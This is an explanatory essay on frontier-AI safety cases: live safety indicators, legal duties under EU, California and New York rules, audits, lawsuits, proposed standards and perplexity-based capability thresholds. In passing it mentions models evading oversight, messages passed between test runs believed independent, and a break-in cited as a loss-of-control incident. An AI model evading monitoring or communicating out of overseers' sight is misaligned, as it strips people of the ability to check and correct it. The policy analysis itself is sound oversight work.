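The evidence in a safety case goes out of date while the system is in use. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that links claims in a safety case to measurements of the system in use. The idea comes from driverless cars, where engineers call these measurements safety performance indicators. If a measurement crosses its limit, somebody has to review the claim again. The paper demonstrates the method on the cyber template.

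In the hospital pharmacy, suppose the AI checker misses a dangerous error in 10 of every 10,000 prescriptions and the pharmacist catches 95% of those errors. That leaves 0.5 errors per 10,000 prescriptions, half the main claim's limit of 1 per 10,000. If she catches only 90%, the rate reaches the limit. The hospital therefore plants 200 errors a month, which it removes before anyone dispenses the drugs, and reopens the claim if she misses 15 or more.

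She would miss about ten in a normal month, so chance alone would cause a false alarm roughly once a year. If her true detection rate had fallen to 90%, the alarm would go off in about nine months out of ten. The hospital could then give her more time for each prescription, or stop using the checker until it had found the cause.

Indicators work only for assumptions that someone has thought to measure. Before July, OpenAI would have needed an indicator for messages between test runs it believed were independent. Cârlan and colleagues also leave aside whether the original argument is correct, so a dynamic safety case can be up to date and still rest on a bad argument.

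### What the law requires in December 2026

The closest legal equivalent to a safety case is the model report in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code has to give the EU AI Office a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and explain how it decided to proceed.

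These are many of the main parts of a safety case, though the Code doesn't require a diagram of claims or a warrant for every step. It also doesn't require the developer to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new connections to other software increase the risk.

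California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not punish employees who raise serious concerns. It doesn't have to convince anyone that the remaining risk is acceptable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety protocols and incident reports.

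Disclosure can still expose a bad argument, especially if an employee can safely say that the published version is misleading. But the authorities may learn of the danger only after the developer has taken the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and only some risks from internal use, such as a model evading oversight. TensorFeed observes that large developers now keep one document for the law and another that they can revise at will. The September guidelines are the second kind, so OpenAI could weaken them without changing its legal commitments.

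Audit is a separate duty from disclosure and justification. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessor might confirm that every control works as described without deciding whether the controls are enough.

Courts may also end up deciding. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Florida's attorney general had already asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its guardrails. Unlike an outside assessor, a court can compel a company to stop, but it usually gets involved after something has gone wrong.

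### Safeguards as a condition of further progress

In late 2026, governments and companies began to discuss common rules for the evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. In October, AISI offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help develop practices that could later become formal standards, partly because risks now appear during development. It said it was not trying to impose requirements.

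OpenAI had made a similar proposal for international standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its hope for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". With such definitions, an approver could refuse a safety case for failing a known standard, not just because she found it unconvincing. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* says the standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release.

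On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

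To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A lower figure means better prediction. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

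Perplexity depends on how the developer divides the text. Suppose two developers' models each give the same sentence a probability of one in 4,096. The perplexity is 4 for a developer who splits the sentence into six pieces and 2 for one who splits it into twelve, although the models predicted it equally well. Developers would have to agree on the text and on a common unit before they could use the same limit.

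Even then, perplexity would miss some progress. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could make a model more dangerous without crossing the limit. He reportedly also accepts that the measure is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures either, because they come from its internal code.

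In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes a related plan that would let outside auditors make a company halt development if they find its safety case unconvincing. He objects that a rule about deployment ignores other dangers, such as the theft of research ideas, and might stop a company too late. A review before training, as in OpenAI's guidelines, would partly meet the second objection.

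Westover's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Strict auditors would refuse, and development would stop. Westover expects them to give in, and the company to continue with their approval. The outcome would depend largely on who appoints the auditors and who can overrule them. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open how to enforce its limits and what part governments would play.
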